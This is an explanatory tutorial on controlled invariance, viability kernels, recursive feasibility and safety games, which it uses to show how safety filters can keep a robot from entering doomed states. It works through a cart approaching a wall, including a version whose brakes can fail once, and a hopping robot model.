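# Controlled invariance and recursive feasibility: how to guarantee that a robot always has a safe action

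## How a robot can obey every limit and still run out of safe actions

A robot can be within every safety limit and still be heading for a violation it can no longer prevent. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper on applying control methods to AI systems, treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Engineers address it with two properties from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. These properties, controlled invariance and recursive feasibility, guarantee that the robot will always have a safe action available.

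In control engineering, a robot's state is the list of numbers that, together with the robot's actions, determine what happens to it next. For a car on a straight road, the state can be its position and speed. At each time step the robot takes an action, such as braking, and a rule called the dynamics gives the next state. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the dynamics as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, and wₖ is a disturbance the robot does not choose, such as a gust of wind. A policy is any rule that picks the action from the state, whether an engineer wrote it or a neural network learned it.

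The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule now, whatever happens next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft that fly in formation and must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state has eight numbers, the positions and velocities of both aircraft, but the rule concerns only the positions. Two aircraft 31 metres apart are therefore in the constraint set even if they are closing so fast that no manoeuvre can stop them from breaking the rule a few seconds later.

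Many robots now run learned policies instead of hand-written ones. A vision-language-action model, for instance, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It learns to reproduce human demonstrations, but this training doesn't by itself enforce any limits. Engineers therefore often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe actions, usually with the closest safe one. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) added such a filter to two vision-language-action models controlling a real arm with obstacles in its path. With a filter and more varied demonstrations, the arm completed its task without a collision in up to 90% of trials, compared with none for the ordinary policies.

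Safety filters are also used on machines that people operate. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Until then, the aircraft had not violated the requirement to stay above the ground. A filter that intervened only when it predicted an altitude below zero at the next instant would have acted too late to save the pilot.

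### A cart driving towards a wall

A very small model is enough to show how a filter goes wrong. A cart drives along a straight track towards a wall. Its speed v is a whole number of metres per second from 0 to 4, and d is its distance to the wall in quarter metres, so that d = 8 means 2 metres. Each step lasts half a second. In each step the cart brakes (a = -1), coasts (a = 0) or accelerates (a = +1), and the dynamics are

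v becomes v + a

d becomes d - (2v + a).

The second line follows from the first because the cart's average speed over the step is v + a/2 metres per second. In half a second it travels v/2 + a/4 metres, which is (2v + a) quarter-metres. The cart cannot reverse or exceed its top speed, so it cannot brake at v = 0 or accelerate at v = 4. There are no disturbances. The only safety rule is d ≥ 0, so the constraint set is every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed.

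The obvious filter computes the next state for each proposed action and blocks the action if d would become negative. Suppose the cart is moving at top speed 4 metres from the wall, and the policy coasts for one step before braking.

| Time | d | v | Action | Next d | One-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16 | 4 | coast | 8 | passes |
| 0.5 s | 8 | 4 | brake | 1 | passes |
| 1.0 s | 1 | 3 | brake | -4 | fails |

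At d = 8 and v = 4, the filter allows every action available to the cart. Braking leads to d = 1, and coasting leads to d = 0, which the rule still allows. If the cart brakes, half a second later it is at d = 1 and v = 3. Braking then gives d = -4, coasting gives -5 and accelerating gives -6, so the filter must reject all three and has no safe action to substitute. Even under full braking, the model puts the cart 1 metre past the face of the wall.

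The mistake was to coast at d = 16. If the cart had braked there and kept braking, d would have fallen through 9, 4, 1 and 0 while v fell through 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the cart would have stopped exactly at the wall. Once it had coasted, no sequence of actions could keep it from hitting the wall, yet the filter blocked nothing until a full second after the cart began to coast. Engineers who repair learned controllers face the same delay. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing the actions that lead directly to unsafe states is not enough, because the action that caused the violation may have come many steps earlier.

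The cart's problem does not depend on distance and speed being whole numbers. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) works through the continuous version, in which a robot moves along a line towards a fixed object. At speed v and maximum deceleration a_max, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a_max) to stop. If it is any closer than that, it has not yet collided but will crash whatever it does. The cart can lose 1 m/s every half second, a deceleration of 2 m/s², so it needs v²/4 metres to stop. That is 25 centimetres at 1 m/s and 4 metres at its top speed of 4 m/s. At d = 8 (2 metres) and v = 4, it had half the distance it needed.

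### Failed, doomed and viable states

The cart's states fall into three groups. A state has failed if d is negative. A doomed state is inside the constraint set, but no choice of actions can avoid a later violation; d = 8 with v = 4 is doomed, and so is d = 1 with v = 3. From a viable state, some choice of actions keeps the cart inside the constraint set forever. Any state at rest in front of the wall is viable, since the cart can stay there, and d = 16 with v = 4 is barely viable. Kalisiak and van de Panne make the same division in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes* for a rocket that must land softly on limited thrust. There, the doomed states are those in which the rocket is still in the air but falling too fast for its engine to stop it in time.

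A viable state has a safe way out, but a policy can lose it in one step, as the cart did. A state is doomed only if no action the robot could take would keep it safe, so an experiment that tests only some actions can wrongly suggest that one is. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) gave a filter an exact copy of a simulator and had it test several candidate movements from a vision-language-action policy, each half a second long. On one benchmark, none of 64 candidates was safe at 43% of the decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe. This doesn't show that the robot was doomed at all of those decisions, because the candidates all came from the same policy. Letting the filter try two simple lifting motions when every candidate failed raised the share of safe episodes by 5.8 percentage points, so in at least some of those states a safe action existed that the policy had not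 proposed.

Motion planning researchers call doomed states inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The term is narrower than "doomed", which covers the violation of any safety rule, such as a tilt limit or a minimum altitude. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, LaValle (2020) imagines a small aircraft that flies into a cave of winding corridors with no way out. Every state inside the cave is doomed, however far away the nearest rock is, and so is every state outside from which the aircraft can no longer avoid flying in. Doom spreads backwards because a state is doomed if every action from it leads to a state that has failed or is doomed.

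Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists speed, orientation and nearby moving objects among the reasons why a robot some way from an obstacle may be unable to avoid it. Fraichard gives a formula for the effect of a moving object. If a robot travelling at speed v meets an object approaching at speed v_b, it has to stop and then back away at v_b, and the distance it needs grows to (v + v_b)²/(2a_max). At 3 m/s, a robot with the cart's brakes and an equally strong reverse gear needs 2.25 metres to avoid a fixed wall and 4 metres to avoid an object approaching at 1 m/s.

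The word "safe" is confusing here because papers define it differently. Hobbs and colleagues define a safe set as one that the robot never leaves under a given controller, so it cannot contain a doomed state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every state that has not failed as safe, including some that inevitably lead to failure. The term "constraint set" avoids this ambiguity.

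### Satisfying the constraint now and being able to go on satisfying it

The one-step filter did not distinguish between satisfying the constraint now and staying in a set of states from which the robot can always continue to satisfy it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything wrong, because it must never enter a state from which it can't avoid going over.

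An emergency stop works only if it begins while the state is still viable, and the one-step check does not detect when the state is about to stop being viable. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a robot arm that falls back to an emergency stop whenever no safe correction of the proposed action exists. This helps if the machine can halt in the room it has left. For the cart, an emergency stop is just braking, and at d = 1 and v = 3 the cart hits the wall even while braking.

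Looking further ahead works for the cart if it looks far enough. Two steps are not enough, because coasting at d = 16 and then braking gives d = 8 and d = 1, which are both allowed, so the check misses the collision that follows. Five steps are enough, because after any action four steps of braking bring the cart to rest, and a cart at rest stays where it is. Fraichard accepts this reasoning for static surroundings, where it is enough for a robot to look ahead as far as its stopping time. Among moving objects, the collision may lie arbitrarily far in the future, so no fixed look-ahead is long enough in general.

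Operating without collisions among people who can step aside is weak evidence that a robot never entered a doomed state. Fraichard examined museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions. All of their avoidance schemes either treated moving objects as stationary or predicted their motion only up to a fixed time. Fraichard suggests, as a deliberately provocative conjecture that the paper does not test, that the people around the robots had been getting out of the way.

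A one-step check is enough if it tests whether the next state is viable, rather than only whether it obeys the limits. The basic filter of Kalisiak and van de Panne passes the operator's input if the next state is viable and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that leads to a viable state. Such an input always exists, because if every action led to a failed or doomed state, the present state would itself be doomed, and the filter has never let the robot into a doomed state. At d = 16, the filter makes the cart brake instead of coast, because coasting would lead to d = 8 with v = 4, which is not viable. The filter requires the set of viable states, which is easy to find for a cart but can be very hard to find for a robot with many joints.

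Four ideas from different fields address that difficulty. A controlled invariant set is a set in which every state has at least one available action that keeps the next state in the set. If such a set lies within the robot's constraint set, a robot that starts inside it and always takes one of those actions never runs out of safe actions. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states and the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, so a filter that uses it blocks an action only when the action would lead to failure or make it unavoidable. In a safety game, the robot picks actions and an environment picks the outcomes the robot does not control. The winning region of the game is the set of states from which the robot can stay safe whatever the environment does. Recursive feasibility is a property of controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the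 first step and plan again. It means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Designers commonly ensure this by making each plan end in an invariant set.

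## Controlled invariant sets and the viability kernel

To show directly that a state is viable, an engineer would have to find an endless sequence of actions and confirm that none of them breaks a rule. With controlled invariance, the engineer instead checks a single step for a whole set of permitted states, confirming that from each one some allowed action keeps the robot in the set.

Write K for the constraint set, U(x) for the actions available in state x, and f(x, u) for the next state, leaving disturbances aside for now. A set C is controlled invariant if

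for every x in C there is some u in U(x) with f(x, u) in C.

The action can differ from state to state, and the robot may have other actions that lead out of C. For example, when the cart brakes from top speed at 4 metres, it passes through five states (d, v), which are (16, 4), (9, 3), (4, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). These states form a controlled invariant set because braking takes the cart from each of the first four to the next, and coasting at (0, 0) leaves it where it is. Coasting at (16, 4) would take the cart out of the set to the doomed state (8, 4), but the set is still controlled invariant because the cart can brake instead.

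Suppose that C lies inside K and that the robot starts in C. Whenever the robot is in C, the definition guarantees an action that keeps it in C at the next step. If the robot always takes such an action, then by induction it is in C at every step and always has an action that keeps it there. It never breaks a rule, because every state in C is also in K. The proof requires only that the policy always picks an action that stays in C, so when there are several, a neural network can choose among them by any criterion.

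### Some action, one policy or every action

Authors use "invariant" for several properties that are easy to confuse. If the policy π is fixed, a set is forward invariant (or positively invariant) when f(x, π(x)) is in the set for every x in it. A system that starts in such a set stays in it at all later times, as Blanchini and Miani (2008) describe in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*. A set is controlled invariant exactly when at least one policy makes it forward invariant, since one can build such a policy by picking, for each state in the set, an action that keeps the system in the set.

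A much stricter property requires every available action to keep the state in the set. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability*, contrasts the invariance kernel, which contains the states that remain safe whatever the input, with the viability kernel, which contains those that remain safe under some input. A third kernel, the discriminating kernel, contains the states that the robot can keep safe despite an adversarial disturbance. For the cart, the invariance and viability kernels of the constraint set are very different.

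| Property | What must lead back into the set | Largest such set for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled invariant | at least one available action | d ≥ v² |
| Forward invariant, policy "brake until at rest" | braking | d ≥ v² |
| Forward invariant, policy "always coast" | coasting | v = 0 and d ≥ 0 |
| Invariant under every input | all available actions | empty |

The set in the last row is empty because, from any state, some sequence of inputs drives the cart into the wall. A designer who required a set to be safe under every input would conclude that the cart can't be used at all. The second row shows that a simple policy, always braking, can be enough to keep the robot in the largest controlled invariant set, although a robot that only braked would be of little use.

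### The largest controlled invariant set

The cart has many controlled invariant sets, from a single state at rest to the set d ≥ v². K always contains a largest one, because any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. If x is in the union, it belongs to at least one of the sets, say C. Some action takes the robot from x to a state in C, and that state is also in the union. The union of all the controlled invariant sets inside K is therefore controlled invariant, and it contains every other one. This union is called the viability kernel of K.

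The kernel is also the set of all viable states. Every state in the kernel is viable by the induction above. Conversely, from any viable state, some sequence of actions keeps the robot in K forever. After the first action, the rest of the sequence still keeps the robot in K forever, so the state it has reached is viable too. The viable states therefore form a controlled invariant set inside K, so the kernel contains them all.

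The kernel can be empty. If the cart could not slow below 1 m/s, it would eventually reach the wall from any distance, so no state in the constraint set would be in the kernel. Giving a robot more actions can enlarge its kernel but never shrink it, because every action that kept it safe before is still available.

A subset of the viability kernel is not always a more cautious substitute for the whole kernel, because it may not be controlled invariant. Take the cart's viable states with v ≥ 3. At (9, 3) the cart must brake, since coasting leads to (3, 3) and accelerating leads to (2, 4), neither of which is viable. Braking leads to (4, 2), which is viable but outside the chosen set. No part of this set is controlled invariant, because a cart that never drops below 3 m/s eventually runs out of track.

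A safety margin that looks sensible can lead to the same mistake. Consider a rule that the cart must stay at least one second from the wall at its current speed, which in quarter metres means d ≥ 4v. Every state that satisfies this rule is viable, because 4v is at least v² for speeds up to 4. At (16, 4) the gap is exactly one second. Braking leads to (9, 3), where the gap is 2.25 metres at 3 m/s, or three quarters of a second. Coasting leads to (8, 4), where the gap is half a second. A filter that enforced the rule would reject both actions, leaving the cart with no permitted action even though it could still stop in time.

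Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) state the corresponding facts for sets of state-action pairs, which specify the actions a robot may take in each state, in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. The union of two valid sets is also valid, but a subset of a valid set may not be. A designer can remove actions from a valid set as long as each state in it keeps at least one. Removing states is riskier, because actions allowed in other states may lead to them.

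### Finding the kernel by deletion

The argument about unions proves that the kernel exists but gives no way to find it. The standard method starts from the constraint set and repeatedly deletes every state that has no action leading back into what is left:

K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = all states x in Kₙ for which some u in U(x) has f(x, u) in Kₙ.

Each Kₙ contains exactly the states from which the robot can obey the rules for at least n more steps. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) used this kind of backward calculation for control over a fixed number of steps.

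The method never deletes a viable state. Every viable state has an action that leads to another viable state, so if Kₙ contains all the viable states, the next round keeps them all. If a round deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads back into the set, so the set is controlled invariant and lies within the kernel. Since it also contains every viable state, it equals the kernel, and the method can stop.

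For the cart, each Kₙ can be described by one number per speed, the smallest distance d in the set at that speed. Braking from speed v uses 2v - 1 quarter metres and leaves the cart at speed v - 1. Braking always requires the smallest d of any action, so the smallest distance for speed v in each round is 2v - 1 plus the smallest distance for speed v - 1 in the previous round.

| Speed v | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | K₄ |
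|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

At top speed, the required distance rises over four rounds from 0 to 7, then to 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 and 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16. A fifth round changes nothing, so K₄ is the kernel. The sum of the first v odd numbers is v², which gives the rule d ≥ v². The required distance in metres is v²/4, which is the cart's stopping distance.

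The round in which a state is removed shows how long the robot can avoid failure. The state (1, 3), where every action fails immediately, is removed in the first round, and (8, 4), from which the cart can survive one more step, is removed in the second. From (15, 4), which is a quarter of a metre short of the stopping distance, the cart can brake through three allowed states before it hits the wall on the fourth step.

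Stopping the calculation early is dangerous because the sets shrink towards the kernel from outside. K₂ still contains the doomed state (12, 4), so a filter built on K₂ could let the cart into that state and then have no safe action left. Before the final round, the states already removed are certainly doomed, but the method has not yet proved that any remaining state is viable.

The method also fixes designs like the one-second rule. If the first set is d ≥ 4v instead of the constraint set, two rounds of deletion produce the largest controlled invariant set inside d ≥ 4v. At speeds 0 to 4, the required distances are then 0, 4, 8, 13 and 20. To keep a one-second gap all the way to the wall, a cart at top speed must start braking 5 metres away instead of 4.

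Computing the viability kernel on a grid takes work that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which can make it impractical for more complex robots.

### When the deletion never finishes

With infinitely many states, every round may delete something. The natural candidate for the kernel is then the intersection of all the Kₙ, the set of states that survive every round. This set always contains the kernel, but it can also contain states that are not in the kernel.

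In one example, a system's states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus a failed state. From 0 the controller can jump to any n ≥ 1. It then has no more choices, and the state counts down by one per step until it reaches 1, which leads to failure. Round n of deletion removes state n, so every state from 1 upwards is eventually removed. State 0 is never removed, because after n rounds the controller can still jump to n + 1. But every state it can reach from 0 leads to failure, so the kernel is empty, even though the controller can delay failure for any finite number of steps.

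The defect is that the right action at 0 depends on how long one wants to survive, and no single action works for every length of time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that a trajectory fails within finite time once it leaves the kernel. The countdown is an example in which this time has no upper limit.

If the robot has only finitely many actions in each state, the states that survive every round are exactly the viability kernel. Let x be a state that survives every round. For each n, some action leads from x into Kₙ. Because there are only finitely many actions, at least one leads into Kₙ for infinitely many values of n, and because the sets are nested, that action leads into all of them. So x has an action that leads to another state surviving every round, and the set of surviving states is therefore controlled invariant. This result applies to any robot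 that chooses from a fixed, finite set of manoeuvres, however many states it has.

Motors usually offer a continuous range of actions rather than a finite set. For that case, Bertsekas gave a more general condition when he extended the earlier work to unlimited time. The condition concerns the set, at each round, of pairs (x, u) in which x is a state still in play and u is an available action that leads back into the current set. If these sets of pairs are non-empty and compact from some round onwards, the states that survive every round are exactly the kernel, and the kernel is not empty. For lists of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edges and stays within a finite distance of the origin. The proof is like the one for finitely many actions, but it replaces the action that recurs infinitely often with a sequence of actions that converges to a limit.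 Compactness ensures that the limit is itself an available action that works for every n.

A designer can often verify this without computing the sets. For instance, if every Kₙ is non-empty, it holds when the next state depends continuously on the current state and action, any disturbance is additive, and both the constraint set and a fixed set of available actions are closed and bounded. Joint and torque limits usually define such sets.

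A small change to the countdown shows why the set of choices must include its edges. Suppose a controller can set an error to any value above 0 and up to 1, after which the error doubles at each step, and the system fails once it exceeds 1. By choosing a small enough error, the controller can delay failure for any finite number of steps, but not forever. If it can also choose an error of exactly 0, the system stays safe indefinitely. The original set of choices was bounded, but it excluded the edge point 0. Impacts, such as a robot's foot striking the ground, can break the continuity requirement. The limit may still be the kernel in such cases, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

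### Continuous time and Nagumo's condition

A real cart moves continuously, so there is no "next state" to test. Instead, we test velocities on the boundary of the set. This test goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains that, geometrically, the velocity must point into the set or along its edge.

To make this exact for sets with corners, mathematicians use the tangent cone. For a closed set C and a point x in it,

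T(x) = all velocities z for which lim inf (as h falls to 0) of dist(x + hz, C)/h = 0,

where dist is the distance to the set. In words, z belongs to the cone if a robot that moves from x with velocity z for a very short time h ends up in C, or misses it by a distance that is negligible compared with h. Away from the boundary every velocity qualifies, so only boundary points need checking. For a system without a choice of action, dx/dt = f(x), Nagumo's condition is that f(x) is in T(x) for every x in C. With actions, as *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) sets out, it becomes

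for every x on the boundary of C there is some u in U with f(x, u) in T(x).

This condition is the continuous counterpart of "some action keeps the next state in the set". Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, list assumptions under which it is both necessary and sufficient, including that the velocities available at each state form a closed, bounded and convex set. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, considers systems without actions and notes that if the equations allow several futures from the same state, Nagumo's condition ensures only that at least one of them stays in the set. In most robot models, the future is unique once the policy is fixed, so the condition ensures that this future stays in the set.

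For the cart, let D be its distance from the wall in metres and V its speed, so that D changes at the rate -V and V at the rate a, where a can't be lower than -2. On the boundary of the constraint set, at D = 0 with V > 0, the distance shrinks whatever the cart does. No action meets the condition, so the constraint set is not controlled invariant. For the set D ≥ V²/4, the margin D - V²/4 changes at the rate -V - Va/2. Under full braking, with a = -2, this rate is zero, and the cart's state moves along the boundary until the cart stops at the wall. Under any weaker braking the rate is negative and the cart leaves the set, so full braking is the only acceptable action at boundary points where V > 0.

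Blanchini and Miani use the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 to show how to check invariance at a corner. Their system has velocities -x₁ + αx₂ and -βx₁ - x₂, where α and β are unknown constants between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 1) the velocity is (-1 + α, -1 - β). Neither component is positive, so the state can't cross either edge there. Along the rest of the right-hand edge, the first component is -1 + αx₂, which is never positive. The same reasoning applies to the other sides, so the square is forward invariant for every permitted α and β.

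Checking only the boundary is not enough in discrete time, because a robot can cross it between time steps. At (20, 4) the cart is one metre inside its kernel, but if it coasts for half a second it reaches (12, 4), where no sequence of actions can keep it safe.

A cart whose state slides along the boundary leaves the set at once if its brakes are slightly weaker than the model assumes. The stricter Dubovitskij-Miljutin cone contains a velocity only if all sufficiently similar velocities also lead into the set, so it excludes the velocity that full braking produces on the boundary of the cart's kernel. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, proves an equivalence like Nagumo's between this cone and a stronger form of invariance, defined by adding perturbations to the dynamics.

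Deletion also needs more care in continuous time. Frankowska and Quincampoix point out that, for ordinary solid regions, it achieves nothing to remove the boundary points at which every available velocity points outwards and then add back the edge of what remains to keep the set closed, because adding back the edge restores the points just removed. They instead delete a small ball around each such point. If every velocity there points outwards by a clear margin, the same must be true of nearby states. They use the margin, the top speed and the rate at which velocities vary to calculate how large a ball they can safely remove, and they prove that the resulting sets shrink exactly to the kernel. Mitchell describes a more practical scheme that advances in short time steps. It first trims the constraint set by the greatest distance the system can travel in one step, so that the system can't leave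 the original set and return between two checks.

### A hopping robot

We can calculate the cart's kernel from its stopping distance, but we have no such formula for legged machines. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) computed the kernel of a standard model of running and hopping, which treats the body as an 80-kilogram point mass on a massless, springy leg 1 metre long. The robot fails when its body hits the ground.

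Heim and Spröwitz described each hop by a single number, the share of the robot's total energy that is due to height rather than forward motion at the top of the hop. This number is enough because the vertical speed there is zero and the total energy never changes in this model. A value of 1 means hopping on the spot, while low values mean fast, flat hops. The robot has one action per hop, the angle at which it sets its leg for landing, from 0 to 30 degrees. With one number for the state and one for the action, they could simulate every combination on a fine grid.

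The kernel was the range from 0.675 to 1. From any state in this range, some landing angle makes the next hop exactly as high as the last, so the robot can keep hopping forever. Below 0.675, every angle leads either to an immediate fall or to a lower hop, and the hops keep getting lower until the robot falls. A robot that starts just below the threshold may look fine for several hops before this happens. At the energy studied, the threshold corresponds to a hop that peaks about 1.6 metres up, with a forward speed of about 3.9 m/s.

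The 0.675 figure was computed on a grid for an idealised leg that loses no energy and never slips, so it is a numerical result about the model, not a proven bound for any machine. It also depends on the 30-degree limit, since a hip that could swing further might make some of the nonviable states viable.

Heim and Spröwitz made unusual use of the viability kernel by starting training runs outside it. From most viable states, a robot with an untrained policy that sets the leg badly falls at once and learns nothing. From a state outside the kernel, where the robot can't avoid eventually falling, the same policy often manages another hop, which gives the learning algorithm something to improve on. Across 50 random starting policies, 60% more training runs succeeded when they could begin outside the kernel. The experiments were in simulation, where falls do no damage.

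### Two traditions and one idea

Control engineers and mathematicians arrived at these sets separately. Bertsekas and Rhodes were interested in systems, such as chemical plants and re-entering spacecraft, that must stay within limits despite unknown but bounded disturbances. They assumed the worst disturbance at every step and worked backwards from the final time to find the states from which the controller could still keep the system within its limits. Bertsekas extended this work to unlimited time in 1972.

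Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory with economies and evolving populations in mind. His *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) illustrates it with prices that must keep total consumption within a scarce supply. While the state is in the interior of the permitted region, the current control can stay the same. If the state reaches the boundary and is heading outwards, the system enters a "crisis" and must find another control or change the region; otherwise the trajectory "dies". Aubin thought it was too early to apply the theory in the engineering sense. In 1990, however, Frankowska and Quincampoix noted that the sets studied in viability theory were those that control theorists called controlled invariant.

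According to Blanchini and Miani, engineers had abandoned the set-based methods of the early 1970s because the computers of the time couldn't handle them. Their book revived these methods for faster machines. They argue that an exact solution can be worth computing even if the robot will run a much simpler controller, because it shows how much performance is lost by using the simpler one.

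## Winning regions of safety games

So far the cart has always done what its dynamics predicted. On a real track its brakes can fail, so its action alone does not determine what happens next. A safety game models this by adding a second player, the environment, that decides whether the brakes work. Treating the environment as an opponent, even though it need not be hostile, means requiring the robot to stay safe under every outcome the model allows.

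A safety game has a set of states, some of them unsafe, and a rule that gives the next state f(x, u, w) when, in state x, the robot picks action u and the environment picks outcome w. The robot wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. A strategy is a rule that picks the robot's action from what has happened so far. A strategy is winning from x if it keeps every game that starts in x out of unsafe states, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot has a winning strategy.

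If each action has only one possible outcome, the environment has nothing to choose, so the winning region is the viability kernel. If actions can have several outcomes, the winning region is the discriminating kernel.

### Who moves first

Imagine a robot that must go through one of two doorways while a person is about to step into one of them. If the robot sees where the person goes and then moves, it can take the other doorway. If it has to commit first, either doorway may turn out to be blocked. The two cases correspond to two conditions on a set C:

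for every outcome w there is an action u with f(x, u, w) in C

there is an action u such that, for every outcome w, f(x, u, w) is in C.

The second condition implies the first, because an action that works for every outcome works for each one separately. The converse fails in the doorway example. If a robot has to choose its action before it knows the outcome, and its designer checks only the first condition, the computed winning region can include states from which the robot loses.

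Published definitions differ on whether the robot or the environment moves first. In the games of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first in each turn and the robot replies. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) models the same example, a water tank with a valve, but lets the controller move first and the environment's reply depend on its action. The two versions are similar, because the environment's move in Alshiekh and colleagues' version is an observation of the current water level, so the uncertain effect of opening the valve shows up in the environment's next move. The choice between them depends on how much the robot knows when it acts. The cart cannot know whether its brakes will work during the coming half second, so the second condition is the right one for it.

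### Deletion with an adversary

The deletion method for the viability kernel needs only one change to compute a winning region:

W₀ = all states that are not unsafe

Wₙ₊₁ = all states x in Wₙ for which some action u has f(x, u, w) in Wₙ for every outcome w.

The new part of the test is "for every outcome w". *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) calls the states that pass the test "controllable predecessors" and repeats the test until the set of states stops changing.

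The proof that the method works also applies here. Once a round deletes no states, the robot wins by always picking an action that keeps the game in the remaining set under every outcome. This strategy depends only on the current state, so remembering earlier moves would not help the robot, provided the state contains everything relevant.

A simple program would recheck every state in every round, and there can be as many rounds as states. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a faster method, which represents the game as a graph with separate positions for the robot's moves and the environment's moves. For each of the robot's positions, the program stores the number of moves that lead to positions not yet deleted. Whenever it deletes a position, it checks the positions one move earlier. If the environment moves at one of these, the program deletes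 it too, since the environment can move to the deleted position. If the robot moves there, the program subtracts one from its count and deletes it when the count reaches zero.

The program handles each move once, so its running time is proportional to the number of moves in the game. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the most fundamental result in the book. A reachability game is the same problem from the opponent's side, where a player tries to force the game into a target set. However, a fine grid over many state variables produces an enormous game, and even a linear-time algorithm is slow on a game that large.

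When there are infinitely many states, the program in *GenSys* (2021) runs the same deletion on formulas that describe sets of states. It may not terminate, but if it does, it returns the largest winning region. *Minkowski games* (2016) shows that, as with the viability kernel, the states that survive every round of deletion are exactly the winning region if the robot has finitely many actions, even if the environment has infinitely many choices.

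For general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always compute the exact set of losing states. Kresse and colleagues therefore search only the part of the game needed to repair a particular controller. Their program follows boxes of possible states forward until one of them might become unsafe, then looks for a different action. Each action can spread a box into several others, so the program needs an action after which every resulting box again has a safe action, and so on. If no alternative works, it goes back one time step and looks for a plan that is one step longer. It also keeps a list of regions it has proved to be losing. This list may be incomplete, but it never includes a state from which the robot could have stayed safe.

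### A cart whose brakes can fail once

Suppose the cart's brakes may fail once, for one step. If they fail while the cart is braking, it coasts for that step. Because it now matters whether the failure has already happened, the game state needs a memory bit in addition to distance and speed. This bit changes when the brakes fail, and the cart can keep track of it by checking whether its speed drops when it brakes.

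After the failure, the game is the old one and the cart wins if d ≥ v². Before the failure, braking at speed v has two possible outcomes:

- The brakes work. The distance falls by 2v - 1, the speed drops to v - 1, and the failure is still to come.
- The brakes fail. The distance falls by 2v, the speed stays at v, and there can be no further failure.

In the second case, the cart needs v² quarter metres after the step, so it needs d ≥ v² + 2v before it. This distance is enough in both cases, because if the brakes work, the cart needs (v - 1)² + 2(v - 1) = v² - 1 at its new speed, which only requires d ≥ v² + 2v - 2 before the step. At top speed the winning region begins at d = 24, or 6 metres from the wall, compared with 4 metres when the brakes never fail.

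Deletion gives the same result. The table shows the smallest surviving distance at each speed before the failure and, for comparison, the final value after the failure.

| Speed v | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₄ | W₅ | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 16 |

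At top speed the required distance grows by 8, 7, 5, 3 and 1. These are the distances the cart covers in successive steps if the brakes fail on the first attempt and then work until it stops. Knowing at the start of a step that the brakes were about to fail would not shorten these distances, because the cart could still do nothing better in that step than coast.

The state d = 20 with v = 4 shows why the bit is necessary. After the failure, the cart can stop from this state with a metre to spare. Before the failure, the state is unsafe because the brakes may fail immediately and leave the cart at d = 12, still at top speed and unable to stop in time. A filter that used only distance and speed would therefore have to reject some safe states or accept some unsafe ones.

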